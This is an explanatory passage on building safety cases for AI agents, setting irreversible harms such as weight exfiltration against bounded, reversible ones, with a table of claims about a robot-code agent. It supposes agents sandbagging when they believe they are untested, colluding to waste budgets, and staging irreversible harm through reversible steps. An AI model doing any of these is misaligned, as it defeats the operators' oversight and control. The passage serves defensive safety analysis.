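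For irreversible harm, the safety case should assume an omniscient adversary wherever it can. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte and can't be compressed, and the only connection out of the building can physically carry at most a gigabyte a day. Sending the weights out would take at least 1,000 days, however clever or well informed the model was. The proof still assumes there is no other way out, but it holds even if the model can form a plan.

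Bounded claims are easier to accept for harm that operators can detect and undo. Suppose a limit fails each day with probability at most 0.001, and each failure lets the AI waste £1,000 of work a day until someone notices. The expected number of failures in a year is at most 0.365, so the expected loss is at most £365 if engineers test the limit every day and repair any fault, but could reach £10,950 if they test it every 30 days. For an irreversible disaster, discovering the failure the next day would not help, and the probability of at least one failure in the year could be as high as about 0.31.

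A company like the fictional one in Barrett and colleagues' study might divide its claims about an AI agent that writes code for robots.

| Harm | Adversary model | Basis for the claim | The claim expires when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent installs unsafe code on robots already in use | Omniscient | The agent has no means of sending code to robots | Anyone changes the agent's permissions or network |
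| A faulty draft escapes a spot check and costs a day's work | Bounded: hidden draw | Physical noise selects the drafts after the agent has finished | The noise source fails a daily test |
| Two agents combine to waste a shared budget | Bounded: isolation | The agents have no files, tools or messages in common | Anyone adds a shared tool |
| The agent does poor work when it believes no one is testing it | Bounded: inferred limit | This version of the model could not tell the tests from real work | The model changes, or three months pass |

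The division creates a new problem because the AI might use a reversible action to prepare an irreversible one. A draft is easy to delete, but if a person later copies it into a robot, the harm is no longer reversible. Barrett and colleagues consider code already shipped in products as one challenge to their example safety case. The omniscient analysis must therefore also cover the boundary and show that no sequence of moves in the less protected part can lead to irreversible harm. The first claim in the table is incomplete until the company has accounted for the people who install the agent's code.

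Sometimes no such proof is available because the useful work involves an irreversible step. A bounded claim may then be the only alternative to abandoning the work. The safety case should set w to 1 and include doubt about the limit in the headline figure. If the operators can tolerate a risk of at most one in a million, q must also be at most one in a million, and it is hard to imagine evidence about what a current AI cannot do that would support such a number.

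Expiry conditions should name events as well as dates. Barrett and colleagues also note that capabilities may grow while a claim is still in force. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed the claims on which its assessment of similar future models depended. METR proposed adding the claim that no other major AI developer was using a Claude model at scale, with possibly weaker safeguards. Such an assumption is useful because someone can check it without estimating a probability, and everyone knows in advance which development would reopen the case.

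Once a limit expires, the analyst should set q to 1 until new evidence justifies a lower value. The combined bound then rises to w, so the operators need a plan for this before they start. In the ten-batch example, they could stop accepting deliveries, or inspect all ten batches until engineers recheck the draw.
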